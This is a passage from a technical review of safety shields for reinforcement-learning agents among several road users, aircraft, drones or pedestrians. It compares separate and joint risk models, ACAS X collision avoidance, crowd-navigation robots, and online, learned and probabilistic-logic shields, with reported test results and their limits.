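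The inaccurate sensors had errors of about half a metre in position and about 0.5 m/s in speed. They also missed some road users and reported others that didn't exist. To compensate, five neural networks each estimated where the car and the pedestrian were, including any hidden behind the obstacle, and the planner combined the values for all five estimates.

This combination is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the car will know everyone's exact position from the next step on. The car therefore has no incentive to edge forward for a better view. Bouton and colleagues accept this because moving towards the goal gives the car a better view anyway.

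The shielded learner had no collisions in 10,000 simulations, which again is consistent with a collision rate of up to about 0.03% in each scenario. In scenario e, it crossed about as fast as the unshielded learner and about twice as fast as the hand-written rules. This is the best result so far for a shield among many participants. The car avoided crashing without coming to a halt, even though new cars and pedestrians kept arriving, with a 10% chance every tenth of a second.

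Scenario c was meant to show the benefit of modelling the car and the pedestrian together. The unshielded learner crossed fastest there and had the most collisions, while the other policies all performed similarly. The yielding car slows down visibly, so even the hand-written rules could exploit it. The comparison didn't include a shield built from single-participant models, so it doesn't show how much modelling the two together helped.

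The team had built a joint shield for one car and one pedestrian, and the earlier left-turn study had used a separate one. But the two studies used different starting positions and pedestrian models, so their results can't provide the missing comparison between the two kinds of shield.

Scenario e also doesn't test whether the program could run fast enough in a real car. The program falls behind real time with more than seven cars and one pedestrian, but a simulation can pause until it finishes.

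### Learning what the separate models miss

The neural network that Bouton and colleagues trained in 2018 to correct the combined results works with utilities, which are expected rewards, instead of safety probabilities. The corrected utility of action a in state s is

U(s, a) = min<sub>i</sub> U<sub>i</sub>(s, a) + c(s, a)

Here U<sub>i</sub> is the utility if participant i were the only one to avoid, and c is the network's correction, which accounts for all participants. Each U<sub>i</sub> stays fixed during training. After each simulated step, the program compares the predicted utility with the reward received plus the discounted utility of the best next action, and adjusts c to reduce the difference.

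The lorry example from the previous section shows what c has to learn. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and a collision −1, holding speed is worth about 1 when either the pedestrian or the lorry is considered alone. Its true value is about −1, so the correction has to be about −2. The network can learn this only from training runs in which the car gets trapped, so if such runs are rare, it may never learn the correction that matters most.

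In the pedestrian-crossing test, where an obstacle hid some of the pedestrians, every method received a million training samples. The corrected methods used half of these for the single-pedestrian utilities and half for the correction.

| Method | Average crossing time, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the utilities | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Minimum of the utilities | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |
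| One network trained on the whole problem | 10.70 s | – |

The correction recovered some of the time lost with the separate models. It was also easier to learn than a complete policy, because the uncorrected utilities already gave a reasonable policy. The best correction for the minimum rule needed about a tenth as much random exploration as the network trained from scratch.

All these times come from the fastest collision-free policies found in a search over many training settings. A policy with no collisions in 1,000 runs could still have a collision rate of 0.3%. Choosing the fastest of many such policies also favours risky ones that happened not to collide.

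The pedestrians in this test ignored one another, but the agents in the paper's second experiment did interact. Ten fishing boats drew on a shared stock, and a central planner decided what proportion of the local fish each could catch. Adding up the boats' separate utilities gave a score of 12.62, barely above the 12.47 from letting every boat take 30% each season. The learned correction raised the score to 13.9. Such a correction can evidently recover some of the performance lost by modeling interacting agents separately, at least when the harm from ignoring their interaction shows up regularly in the reward.

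Collisions are much rarer than a poor catch, and the method offers no guarantee about them. Bouton and colleagues point out that the correction starts out random, can make the policy worse during training and can settle on a poor solution. In a shield, even small errors could let unsafe actions through. If a network added 0.001 to every safety probability, an action with a 0.1% collision risk would pass a threshold of 0.9999. A designer could keep the shield at least as strict as its tables by permitting only corrections that lower the safety probability, but this would lose the time saved by raising overcautious values.

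### Newer tests

Most newer tests of shields with computed guarantees have fewer participants than scenario e. Heck and colleagues represent the other drones in their delivery task only as a zone on the map where a crash can happen. Only one of the five tasks Brorholt and colleagues used in 2026 has a moving opponent, whose random movements took more data to learn than the fixed hazards in the other tasks. The software toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a pursuit game with a single adversary.

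The size of the models explains much of this. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield for a car that meets one other car at a junction in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. Distances from 0 to 100 metres in steps of 2 and speeds from 0 to 20 m/s in steps of 1 give 1,071 combinations per car, so the model has about 1.1 million states. A third car would raise this to 1.2 billion. The shield has to prevent a collision however the other car brakes or accelerates, even if information about that car arrives late. It therefore doesn't need to predict the other driver's behaviour, but it returns to an all-or-nothing test.

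Tests in denser traffic tend to use simpler shields that don't calculate probabilities. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a car on a two- or three-lane highway must keep 20 metres from other vehicles, and its shield allows no risk.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) covers automated cars that change lanes to join a platoon, a line of connected vehicles travelling close together. Its shield uses the time to collision, which is the time two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. It allows a lane change only if this time is at least 2 seconds for both relevant neighbours, and a speed adjustment only if it is at least 1 second. The shorter time to collision determines whether the shield allows the action, as in the minimum rule.

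The policies in this test had learned without a penalty for short times to collision, and they crashed fairly often when the platoon's lane was busy. With the shield, the collision rate fell below 0.001, and the cars abandoned the manoeuvre when they would otherwise have crashed. One of the learned policies still joined the platoon in at least 96.8% of attempts in the denser traffic.

Abandoning a lane change is a good fallback because staying in lane, like waiting at the junction, is usually safe with respect to all other road users. The Pac-Man player has no such option, since ghosts pursue a player who stops. This difference may explain the contrasting results better than the number of participants does. Separate models work well when one cautious action is safe with respect to all participants, and such an action was available in all the successful driving tests.

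### Tests that could expose the errors

The simulated road users mostly behave as the shield's model assumes. In both junction studies, the cars and pedestrians move by the same rules the designers used to compute the tables. In Pac-Man, the shield's model comes from watching ghosts in smaller mazes. A low collision rate therefore shows that the calculation, the grid and the combination rule work together under these assumptions, but it can't show what happens when people behave differently.

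The 2018 crossing study made pedestrians easier to predict in testing than in training, with random speed changes of up to 0.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s. A more demanding test would make them less predictable or have them react to one another in ways the model leaves out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) takes a similar approach with surrounding drivers, varying how closely they follow, how often they speed and how likely they are to behave adversarially.

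None of these studies runs both a separate shield and a joint shield on the same task with several participants. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) develops both a single shield and a set of smaller ones, but it divides the model by area, with one part for each of four rooms. This division is easier because a robot is in only one room at a time, whereas a car has to avoid all participants at once. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), which covers teams of learning agents, compares one shield for the whole team with several smaller shields on small grids. Each smaller shield monitors the agents' actions within one block of the grid, so this division is also by area. The researchers could not compute the joint shields for more than two agents.

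In a small maze, it would be feasible to compare a joint shield with one that treats each ghost separately. Jansen and colleagues' maze with two ghosts has at most 102 squares. A joint model has to record three positions and whose turn it is, which gives at most 102<sup>3</sup> × 3, or about 3.2 million states, only about three times the size of the models they already computed. The player lost 60% of games in this maze, and running a joint shield there would show how many of those losses were due to treating the ghosts separately. For the maze with three ghosts, the same calculation gives up to 3.3 billion states, around the limit of what Koenighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle. With four ghosts, computing a joint shield is infeasible.

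## Evidence from aircraft collision avoidance and robots in crowds

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) advises human pilots, and the robots in the crowd studies plan their own paths, so neither case is a shield around a learned policy. But like the designers of separate shields, designers in both fields predicted or solved for one participant at a time, then combined the results.

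### The table behind ACAS X

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be less than a minute away. It projects both aircraft's paths as straight lines and applies hand-written rules. ACAS X, its intended successor, uses a table to look up the expected penalty for each possible advisory and issues the one with the lowest. Its developers computed the table by value iteration on a model of two aircraft.

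*Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013) describes an early version. Each state records the intruder's relative altitude (31 values), the vertical speed of each aircraft (25 values each), the time until they meet horizontally (41 values), and the current advisory and whether the pilot has started to follow it (19 values). That makes about 15 million states. The intruder accelerates up or down at random, and a pilot who has received a first advisory has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow it.

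ACAS X assigns a penalty of 0.65 to a near-collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The penalty is 0.008 for reversing an advisory and 0.0023 for an alert when the aircraft are approaching each other slowly in altitude. Ignoring the smaller terms, such an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than 0.0023 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.35 percentage points. ACAS X therefore weighs near-collisions against other penalties, whereas a shield would limit their probability.

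Even with two aircraft, the collision avoidance problem was almost too large to compute, because a full description of their motion takes seven variables. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos divided it into two smaller problems in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*. The first calculation gives the penalty for each advisory at every possible time until the aircraft meet. The second gives the probability of each of those times from the aircraft's horizontal movements. The onboard computer then averages the penalties, weighted by these probabilities. This reduced the table from over a terabyte to 500 megabytes. The result is approximate, but the two parts can't call for conflicting manoeuvres, because the advisories affect only vertical movement and only the first part chooses between them.

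A second intruder adds its own altitude and vertical speed, which alone would multiply the number of states on Asmar's grid by 31 × 25 = 775, to almost 12 billion. In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) estimated that each extra intruder would require at least a hundred times more memory and computing time, and judged the storage infeasible.

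### Combining manoeuvres or combining costs

*Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011), also by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, evaluates ways of reusing the two-aircraft solution when there are several intruders. One family of methods combines the manoeuvres recommended for each intruder. The simplest version follows the recommendation for the nearest one. In the report's example, an aircraft is between two intruders 400 feet apart in altitude, slightly closer to the upper one. The method advises the pilot to descend, straight towards the lower intruder, and has to reverse the advisory later. TCAS uses a more careful method of this kind. If all the recommendations are in the same direction, it issues the strongest. Otherwise, a set of rules either selects one direction or limits the vertical speed in both.

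The other family combines the costs, which contain more information than the recommendations. Asmar gives an invented example with two intruders:

| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Cost for intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Higher of the two | 15 | 11 | 8 |

The recommendations for the two intruders are "descend" and "climb", which give no basis for choosing between the actions. Climbing has a very low cost for one intruder and a high cost for the other, while descending has a moderate cost for both. Adding the costs for each action and choosing the lower total selects climbing. Choosing the action whose higher cost is lowest selects descending. This second method is the minimum rule from driving, expressed in costs instead of safety probabilities.

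Adding costs counts the cost of the same alert once per intruder, which makes the system alert later. A third method adds only the collision costs and counts the alert cost once. It resembles the union bound but, as with separate shields, the costs it adds can belong to different plans.

Asmar proved that the first two methods never alert before at least one of the separate single-intruder calculations would. If "no alert" has the lowest cost for each intruder separately, it also has the lowest sum and the lowest maximum. Waiting that long can leave too little time, because passing above or below two intruders at different altitudes may take longer than avoiding either one.

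### Simulated encounters with three aircraft

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated 500,000 encounters between one equipped aircraft and two intruders without any collision avoidance system. These are the results with realistic sensor errors and the safer of two cost settings:

| Method | Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
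| TCAS | 296 | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| Sum of costs | 168 | 64.9% | 1.0% |
| Highest cost | 142 | 72.8% | 1.6% |

Taking the highest cost halved near-collisions compared with TCAS but more than doubled reversals. Sensor errors explain much of the increase, since the reversal rate was only 0.7% with perfect sensors.

Asmar's later version added a special advisory for an aircraft caught between two others, which tells the pilot to keep the vertical speed within 250 feet per minute. ACAS X had replaced hand-written rules with an optimised table, but handling several intruders brought some of them back, as hand-written checks decide when to issue this advisory. One check blocks it when an unequipped intruder is within 150 feet vertically and not moving away fast enough, because levelling off would fly the aircraft into the intruder.

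Asmar measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The last column gives the part of ACAS X's risk ratio from near-collisions that would not have happened without the system.

| Encounter | TCAS | ACAS X | Created by ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, both equipped | 0.25% | 0.19% | 0.10% |
| Three aircraft, one equipped | 12.0% | 9.3% | 1.4% |
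| Three aircraft, two equipped | 11.3% | 10.1% | 1.5% |
| Three aircraft, all equipped | 8.9% | 8.2% | 0.2% |

When every aircraft was equipped, adding a third aircraft raised ACAS X's risk ratio 44-fold and reduced its advantage over TCAS from 27% to 8%. The two-aircraft and three-aircraft encounters came from different statistical models, so some of this increase may reflect harder encounters. Without a joint solution for comparison, we can't tell from these figures how many of the near-collisions a better calculation would have prevented.

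With two equipped aircraft and one unequipped, ACAS X created about 15% of the remaining near-collisions, and it created more than TCAS did. Asmar found that in many of these cases, an advisory to avoid the other equipped aircraft had moved the pilot towards the unequipped one. Often the system had then told the pilot to level off, which would have worked if the third aircraft had moved away. Equipped aircraft coordinate by sending each other messages such as "do not climb", but an unequipped aircraft can't take part. When all three were equipped, ACAS X created 2% of the remaining near-collisions.

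These shares probably understate the harm from treating intruders separately. If ACAS X alerts too late to prevent a near-collision that would also have happened without the system, that case counts as unresolved, not as created by the system.

Asmar also ran stress tests in which 3 to 10 aircraft converged on one point within 40 seconds. ACAS X did much better than TCAS with more than three aircraft, and its computing time grew only in proportion to the number of intruders.

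### ACAS X in service

According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the US aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018 as the next standard to replace TCAS. Regulators must still approve equipment built to that standard. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe both systems as accepted international standards, but say that TCAS is the one regulators currently require. They expect TCAS to remain in use well after ACAS X arrives. They write that ACAS X still handles several intruders by choosing the action whose worst result against any single intruder is least bad. If two intruders are equally close on the left and right, this can result in no manoeuvre.

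There appears to be no public record of how ACAS X has performed in real encounters with several aircraft. Asmar cites an analysis that found 3,803 multi-aircraft encounters in nine months of recorded data, or about 14 a day, and 95% of them involved exactly three aircraft.

The nearest substitute is to replay recorded flights. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes testing the new logic on over 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts, but doesn't report separate results for encounters with several intruders. A replay also can't show how the other pilots would have reacted to a different manoeuvre.

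### When the traffic gets denser

Airliners seldom meet more than two others at once, but delivery drones over a city might. Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated drones crossing a square of airspace 10 kilometres wide. They computed a table for two drones much as for ACAS X, except that the drones avoided each other by turning. One version combined the table's results with the minimum rule, and another considered only the nearest drone. A third added a learned correction to the minimum rule, as in the 2018 pedestrian-crossing study.

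Each cell gives the number of near-collisions, defined as passing within 150 metres, per 1,000 flight hours, then the average route length as a multiple of the direct distance.

| Take-offs per km² per hour | No system | Minimum rule | Nearest drone only | Corrected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1, 1.0 | 4.8, 1.1 | 5.0, 1.1 | 3.0, 1.1 |
| 20 | 30.2, 1.0 | 5.4, 1.2 | 8.4, 1.1 | 4.9, 1.2 |
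| 40 | 57.6, 1.0 | 8.2, 3.1 | 16.3, 1.2 | 5.1, 1.4 |
| 60 | 85.5, 1.0 | 92.3, 7.7 | 29.0, 1.3 | 17.4, 1.6 |

The minimum rule worked well up to 20 take-offs, became very inefficient at 40 and collapsed at 60. Li and colleagues explain that the drones' winding routes brought them near more drones, which led to more turns. The rate of near-collisions per flight hour understates the problem. At a constant speed, a route 7.7 times as long takes 7.7 times as long to fly, so each trip had about eight times as many near-collisions as it would have had with no system.

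These simulations show that the minimum rule's excess caution in crowds can become dangerous when every agent is avoiding the others. A test of one cautious drone among drones that ignore it would miss this effect. At the highest density, even the cruder rule of avoiding only the nearest drone was much safer than the minimum rule.

The correction reduced near-collisions per flight hour by about four fifths at the highest density, compared with the plain minimum rule. Its network's inputs included the four nearest drones together, but also the direction and distance of the destination, which the two-drone table leaves out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flying more directly rather than from handling several drones better.

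### Robots that freeze in crowds

A wheeled robot can stop when it finds no safe way forward, whereas a drone has to keep flying. A typical planner predicts each pedestrian's path independently, and the area each person might occupy grows the further ahead it looks. In a dense crowd, these areas soon cover every route, so the planner finds no safe way forward. The robot then stops or makes a needless detour, even though people walk through the same crowd without difficulty. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the freezing robot problem.

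Other researchers had tried to solve this by predicting individuals more accurately or by limiting the uncertainty in the predictions. Trautman and Krause argued that neither addresses the cause. Suppose a row of people is walking towards the robot with no gap wide enough for it. Even a perfect forecast of where they would go if the robot weren't there leaves it no path. In practice someone steps aside and the robot moves over a little too, which opens a path that a planner can't find if it leaves out this cooperation.

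Their alternative starts from the same separate predictions but changes how it combines them:

probability of a set of paths ∝ interaction factor × product of the separate path probabilities

The set includes the robot's own path. The interaction factor is close to 1 when everyone stays well apart and falls towards 0 when two paths come close at the same moment. This makes combinations in which the people and the robot make room for each other more probable, and the robot follows its own path from a highly probable combination. The program estimates these probabilities from random samples of paths, so it doesn't need a joint grid, but it gives no guarantee like those proved for shields on finite models.

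Assuming that people will make room for a robot is riskier in a shield than in a planner. The assumption lowers the calculated chance of a collision, so a shield would let the robot approach people who may not move because they are looking at their phones.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) reports 488 robot runs through crowds in a university cafeteria. The runs compared two cooperative planners with a planner that ignored cooperation, a simple reactive planner and human operators steering by remote control. The better cooperative planner, which also allowed for several possible destinations per person, performed about as well as the human operators at densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre. The planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the better cooperative planner and about twice as often as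 the basic one. The reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

According to the freezing argument, ignoring interaction wastes time, but here it also made the robot less safe, possibly because people find it hard to walk around a robot that hesitates or suddenly changes course. The study is unusual because it tested these methods among real people, who could react in ways no designer had programmed. But it averaged fewer than 100 runs per method, all in one cafeteria, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

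A later experiment showed no such benefit. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) tested a self-balancing robot among people in a laboratory. The same controller used either a neural network trained to predict how pedestrians move around one another or the assumption that each person keeps walking at a constant velocity. The network's predictions remained accurate in the laboratory, but they made the robot no safer or more efficient. This may be because a controller that replans often can correct a poor prediction before it matters. The result also suggests that predicting how people interact with each other is not enough, and that the gain in the cafeteria may have depended on planning for how people would respond to the robot.

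## Tests of shields that are learned or computed during operation

The shields in the junction and Pac-Man tests, like ACAS X, rely on a finished model and a table computed beforehand. Several newer designs do without one or both. For scenes with many participants, the question is whether these designs must still work through every combination of positions or learn about each one from experience.

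### Computing risk only for the next decision

A shield stored as a table covers every state, although an agent visits only a small fraction of them. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed computing risk while the agent runs, and only for states the agent could soon reach.

The method suits agents that make decisions only at certain places. A robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing, and the shield uses the travelling time for its calculations:

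1. It works out where the other agents could be when the robot arrives, and how likely each possibility is.
2. For each exit from the crossing, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision over a fixed number of further steps.
3. When the robot arrives, the shield applies a relative or absolute threshold to these probabilities.

If another agent chooses a route in the meantime, the shield can repeat the calculation, treating that choice as known. Nothing limits how long a calculation takes, so the robot must be able to wait for the result. This method is poorly suited to a car in traffic because the car makes a decision at almost every step, which leaves hardly any time to compute and makes each calculation larger.

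Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game SNAKE. Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all the apples of their own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The shield has to keep the shielded snake from hitting the other snake or its own body.

Researchers timed 200 shield computations with horizons from 10 to 29 steps. Up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds, and the slowest took minutes. Computing time grows exponentially with the horizon because each additional crossing within reach multiplies the number of possible routes.

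A horizon of 15 steps was enough for good protection. A simple learner with this shield never lost a training game through a collision and afterwards won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for the same learner without a shield. The team then trained neural networks with a reward that encouraged cutting off the opponent, which requires getting dangerously close. The table gives wins in 1,000 games after training.

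| Training | Played without a shield | Played with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, tolerated risk 1% | 698 | 906 |
| The same, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Tolerated risk 50%, with the penalty | 741 | 925 |

No snake lost through a collision while the shield was on; they lost only when an opponent finished its apples first. When the shield was turned off, the snakes that had trained with it did worse than the snake that had trained without it. Even a penalty of 100 points for each blocked action was less effective than real collisions at training snakes to avoid danger.

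All these games had only one opponent. According to the complexity analysis by Könighofer and colleagues, each additional snake multiplies the maximum number of states by l<sup>n</sup>, where l is the snake's length and n is the number of crossings it can reach within the horizon. For a snake of length 10 that can reach three crossings, the factor is 1,000.

Online shielding therefore reduces the number of joint states, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of agents. If a car and four participants can each reach only 20 combinations of position and speed within the horizon, the shield has to check 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, joint states instead of the 10<sup>15</sup> in the earlier example. With nine participants, the number rises to about 10<sup>13</sup>.

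The postponement could still be valuable. An online shield that considers a few nearby participants jointly would detect that a car can't avoid both the pedestrian in front and the lorry behind. It could also include participants who react to one another, because each state already records every participant's position. The SNAKE model doesn't include such reactions, since the opponent's choice of route depends only on its own position.

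### Learning the model while the shield runs

Online shielding still requires information about how the other agents behave. In August 2026, Brorholt and colleagues tested a shield that starts without this information. Their method uses an interval MDP, a model built from probability ranges like those described earlier. The ranges narrow as the agent gathers experience, and the program recomputes the shield after every 1,000 training runs.

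The shield normally allows every action whose risk over the horizon is at most θ, so θ = 0.05 corresponds to an absolute threshold of λ = 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows every action whose safety probability is within κ of the highest available. A cautious shield applies these rules using the most dangerous probabilities in each range, and an optimistic shield uses the safest.

For example, suppose the estimated probability of a fatal slip initially ranges from almost 0% to almost 100%, and the agent then slips on 2 of 100 tries. The default estimator narrows the range to between 1.8% and 10.9%. After 20 slips in 1,000 tries, the range is 2.0% to 3.0%. With θ = 0.05 (5%), the cautious shield blocks the action after 100 tries and allows it after 1,000. The optimistic shield allows it both times.

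A cautious shield can get stuck, because an agent never collects data about an action that the shield always blocks. Brorholt and colleagues therefore switch the shield off for 5% of training steps and let the agent pick at random from all actions. Without this exception, the agent stopped looking once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five tasks it missed better ones. However, a run of 100 steps contains about five unprotected steps on average.

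The best interval between updates varied by task. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the chance that a run with the final policy is unsafe.

| Runs between updates | Aircraft | Walking round a predator | Avoiding sinkholes | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94, 12.9% | −10.74, 9.7% | 78.71, 5.4% | −2.32, 0% |
| 1,000 | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.27, 4.5% | 57.05, 3.6% | 8.27, 3.9% |
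| 2,000 | 14.72, 7.0% | 6.06, 4.0% | 57.93, 3.6% | 12.92, 8.2% |

In the gravity task, 99.2% of an unshielded agent's runs were unsafe. A shield that knew the true probabilities lowered this to 4.5%, with an average reward of 19.86. With the default settings, the adaptive shield was about as safe but earned less than half that reward.

The results were less encouraging for the aircraft task, the only one with another moving agent. The chance of an unsafe run was above 5% at every update interval, although θ was 0.05, and the shield relied mostly on its fallback. Caution was also counterproductive, because a cautious shield can hold the agent to a mediocre route. Frequent visits narrow the ranges along a familiar route, which can make it look safer than an untried one.

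With more participants, learning a joint model is even harder than storing one. The designer must know in advance which transitions are possible, and the agent needs data on each of them. Collecting 100 observations for every state and action in the left-turn grid takes about 12 million steps with one pedestrian, and more than 9 billion if another car is added. Estimating each participant's movements separately avoids this growth but brings back the errors of separate models.

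### A learned estimate instead of a table

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) combines a risk budget like the one described earlier with a neural network that estimates danger from experience. The method needs neither the table nor the model, and it handles continuous positions and speeds without a grid. It limits the expected total cost of a run. The designer might assign a cost of 1 to each collision, for example, and later costs count slightly less.

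The network, called the backup critic, estimates the lowest total cost the agent can achieve after each action. The policy assigns each action a probability and a budget. The shield first raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate. If the average budget then exceeds the remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average down to the remaining budget.

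For example, suppose the remaining budget is 0.1, and the policy picks a shortcut or a detour with equal probability. The critic estimates a cost of 0.3 for the shortcut and 0.02 for the detour, so the average is 0.16. If we ignore the discount on future costs, the shield replaces the policy's choice with the detour 43% of the time, since (0.16 − 0.1) ÷ (0.16 − 0.02) ≈ 0.43. The agent then takes the shortcut 29% of the time, and the average cost equals the budget of 0.1.

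The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *ProSh*, a short version for the AAMAS conference, state it as follows, provided that the starting budget is at least the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost:

expected cost ≤ starting budget + 2Δ ÷ (1 − γ)

Here Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the extra term is 200 times Δ. The experiments used cost limits of 5 and 10, so an error of 0.05 for a single state and action would be enough to double the larger limit. In theory, Δ shrinks to zero in some cases, such as when a program learns a complete table with enough exploration. For a neural network in a continuous world, nobody can measure Δ without already knowing the true costs.

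Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also proved that the best shielded policy approaches the best safe one as the critic improves, but only for worlds without randomness. The coin-toss model from the section on whole-run limits shows why randomness matters. The earlier risk-budget shield lets the agent assign its whole budget of 0.5 to the left room. ProSh divides the budget by a fixed formula, which gives each room 0.5. If the fatal action is worth taking only in the left room, an agent using ProSh can take it there only half the time.

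The tests covered six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. In two tasks, the robot had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and its cost stayed below the cost limit throughout training. In two others, it had to circle inside a boundary, and its cost was below the limit after a few steps. In the last two, it had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Its average cost met the limit, but the spread between runs sometimes extended above it. PPO-Saute, which also tracks a safety budget, was the only competing method with comparable safety. It earned the highest reward of any method in one speed task but almost none in the two goal tasks.

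None of these tasks includes another moving agent. In a crowd, ProSh would avoid the exponentially large table, since each extra participant adds only a few inputs to the network. But the critic would have to learn from experience what happens when two participants together trap the agent. The guarantee depends on the critic's largest error, which would probably occur in these situations because they are rare in training.

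### Reweighting actions instead of blocking them

All the shields so far compare a risk with a limit. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, instead multiply the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

π<sup>+</sup>(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s) ÷ Σ<sub>a′</sub> P(safe | s, a′) × π(a′ | s)

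Here π is the original policy and π<sup>+</sup> is the shielded one. Suppose a car's original policy accelerates with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2. If accelerating is safe with probability 0.5 and waiting is always safe, the shielded policy accelerates with probability 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67.

| Safety probability of accelerating | New probability of accelerating | Risk before | Risk after |
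|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 40% | 33.3% |
| 0.98 | 79.7% | 1.6% | 1.59% |

The shielded policy is at least as safe as the original over the period the safety probabilities cover. Its safety is the average of the squared safety probabilities divided by their plain average, and the average of squares is always at least the square of the average. But reweighting does little about small risks. In the last row of the table, it hardly changes anything, while an absolute threshold of 0.99 would block accelerating.

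The safety probabilities come from logical rules and sensor readings, so the designer doesn't need an MDP. In one example, a camera reports an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and a rule says that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The formula is differentiable, so gradients can pass through the shield during training, and the policy learns about the danger of actions it didn't take.

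Yang and colleagues tested the method on a task of collecting stars near fires, a version of Pac-Man and a car-racing game. With noisy sensors, training with the method led to 51.3% fewer violations than training without a shield, and 24.5% fewer than training with a shield that rounds every sensor reading to yes or no. It also earned slightly higher rewards than either. In the racing game, the yes-or-no shield led to 18% more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect sensors, because its rules didn't account for the car's momentum.

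Halving the number of violations still leaves many, and one reason is that the rules usually look only one step ahead. The team extended them in Pac-Man:

| Steps ahead | Squares checked | Size of the compiled rules | Time to evaluate | Normalised violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | Not reported |

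These rules refer to squares of the maze, so they stay the same size however many ghosts there are, but they do so by giving up information about the ghosts. The program treats the readings for different squares as independent and doesn't track which ghost is where, so it can't represent two ghosts closing in from both ends of a corridor. Looking far enough ahead to detect such a trap brings back exponential growth in another form.

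### Judging whole manoeuvres

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to look ahead with less computation. The agent chooses among options, which are short programs of several steps, such as "drive left to the next junction". An option's safety probability is the product of its one-step safety probabilities, averaged over all the ways the option could unfold. An option with ten steps that are each 98% safe has a safety probability of 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.82. The shield then reweights options using the same formula as for actions.

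Computing this average would require a model, so a learned critic estimates it. After each step, the program multiplies that step's safety probability by the critic's estimate for the rest of the option, or by 1 if the option has ended. It then moves the critic's estimate for the previous position towards this product. Ascari and colleagues proved that repeating the exact version of this update leads to the correct value if every option ends within a fixed number of steps.

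The method was tested in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The large map had eight pedestrians and a forbidden military zone. The smaller map had three pedestrians, and with probability 0.3 the car repeated its previous move instead of making the new one. Half the runs took place during school time, when pedestrians stood on the shortest route and the car had to detour.

On the smaller map, the option shield caused 75% fewer violations than the one-step logic shield when the critic learned during training, and 98% fewer when it had learned beforehand. On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The agent with the option shield reached it, with 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent that used the same options. Learning the critic beforehand reduced violations there to almost zero, but it requires a separate data-collection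 phase.

The test provides little evidence about interacting participants, even though it included eight pedestrians. The car observed only its own position and whether it was school time, so the critic could learn which streets were dangerous as if the pedestrians were fixed obstacles. If they moved freely, the critic would need their positions as inputs and experience with many more combinations of positions. The calculation also stops when the option ends, so an option that brings the car safely to a junction with no safe way out still gets a perfect score.

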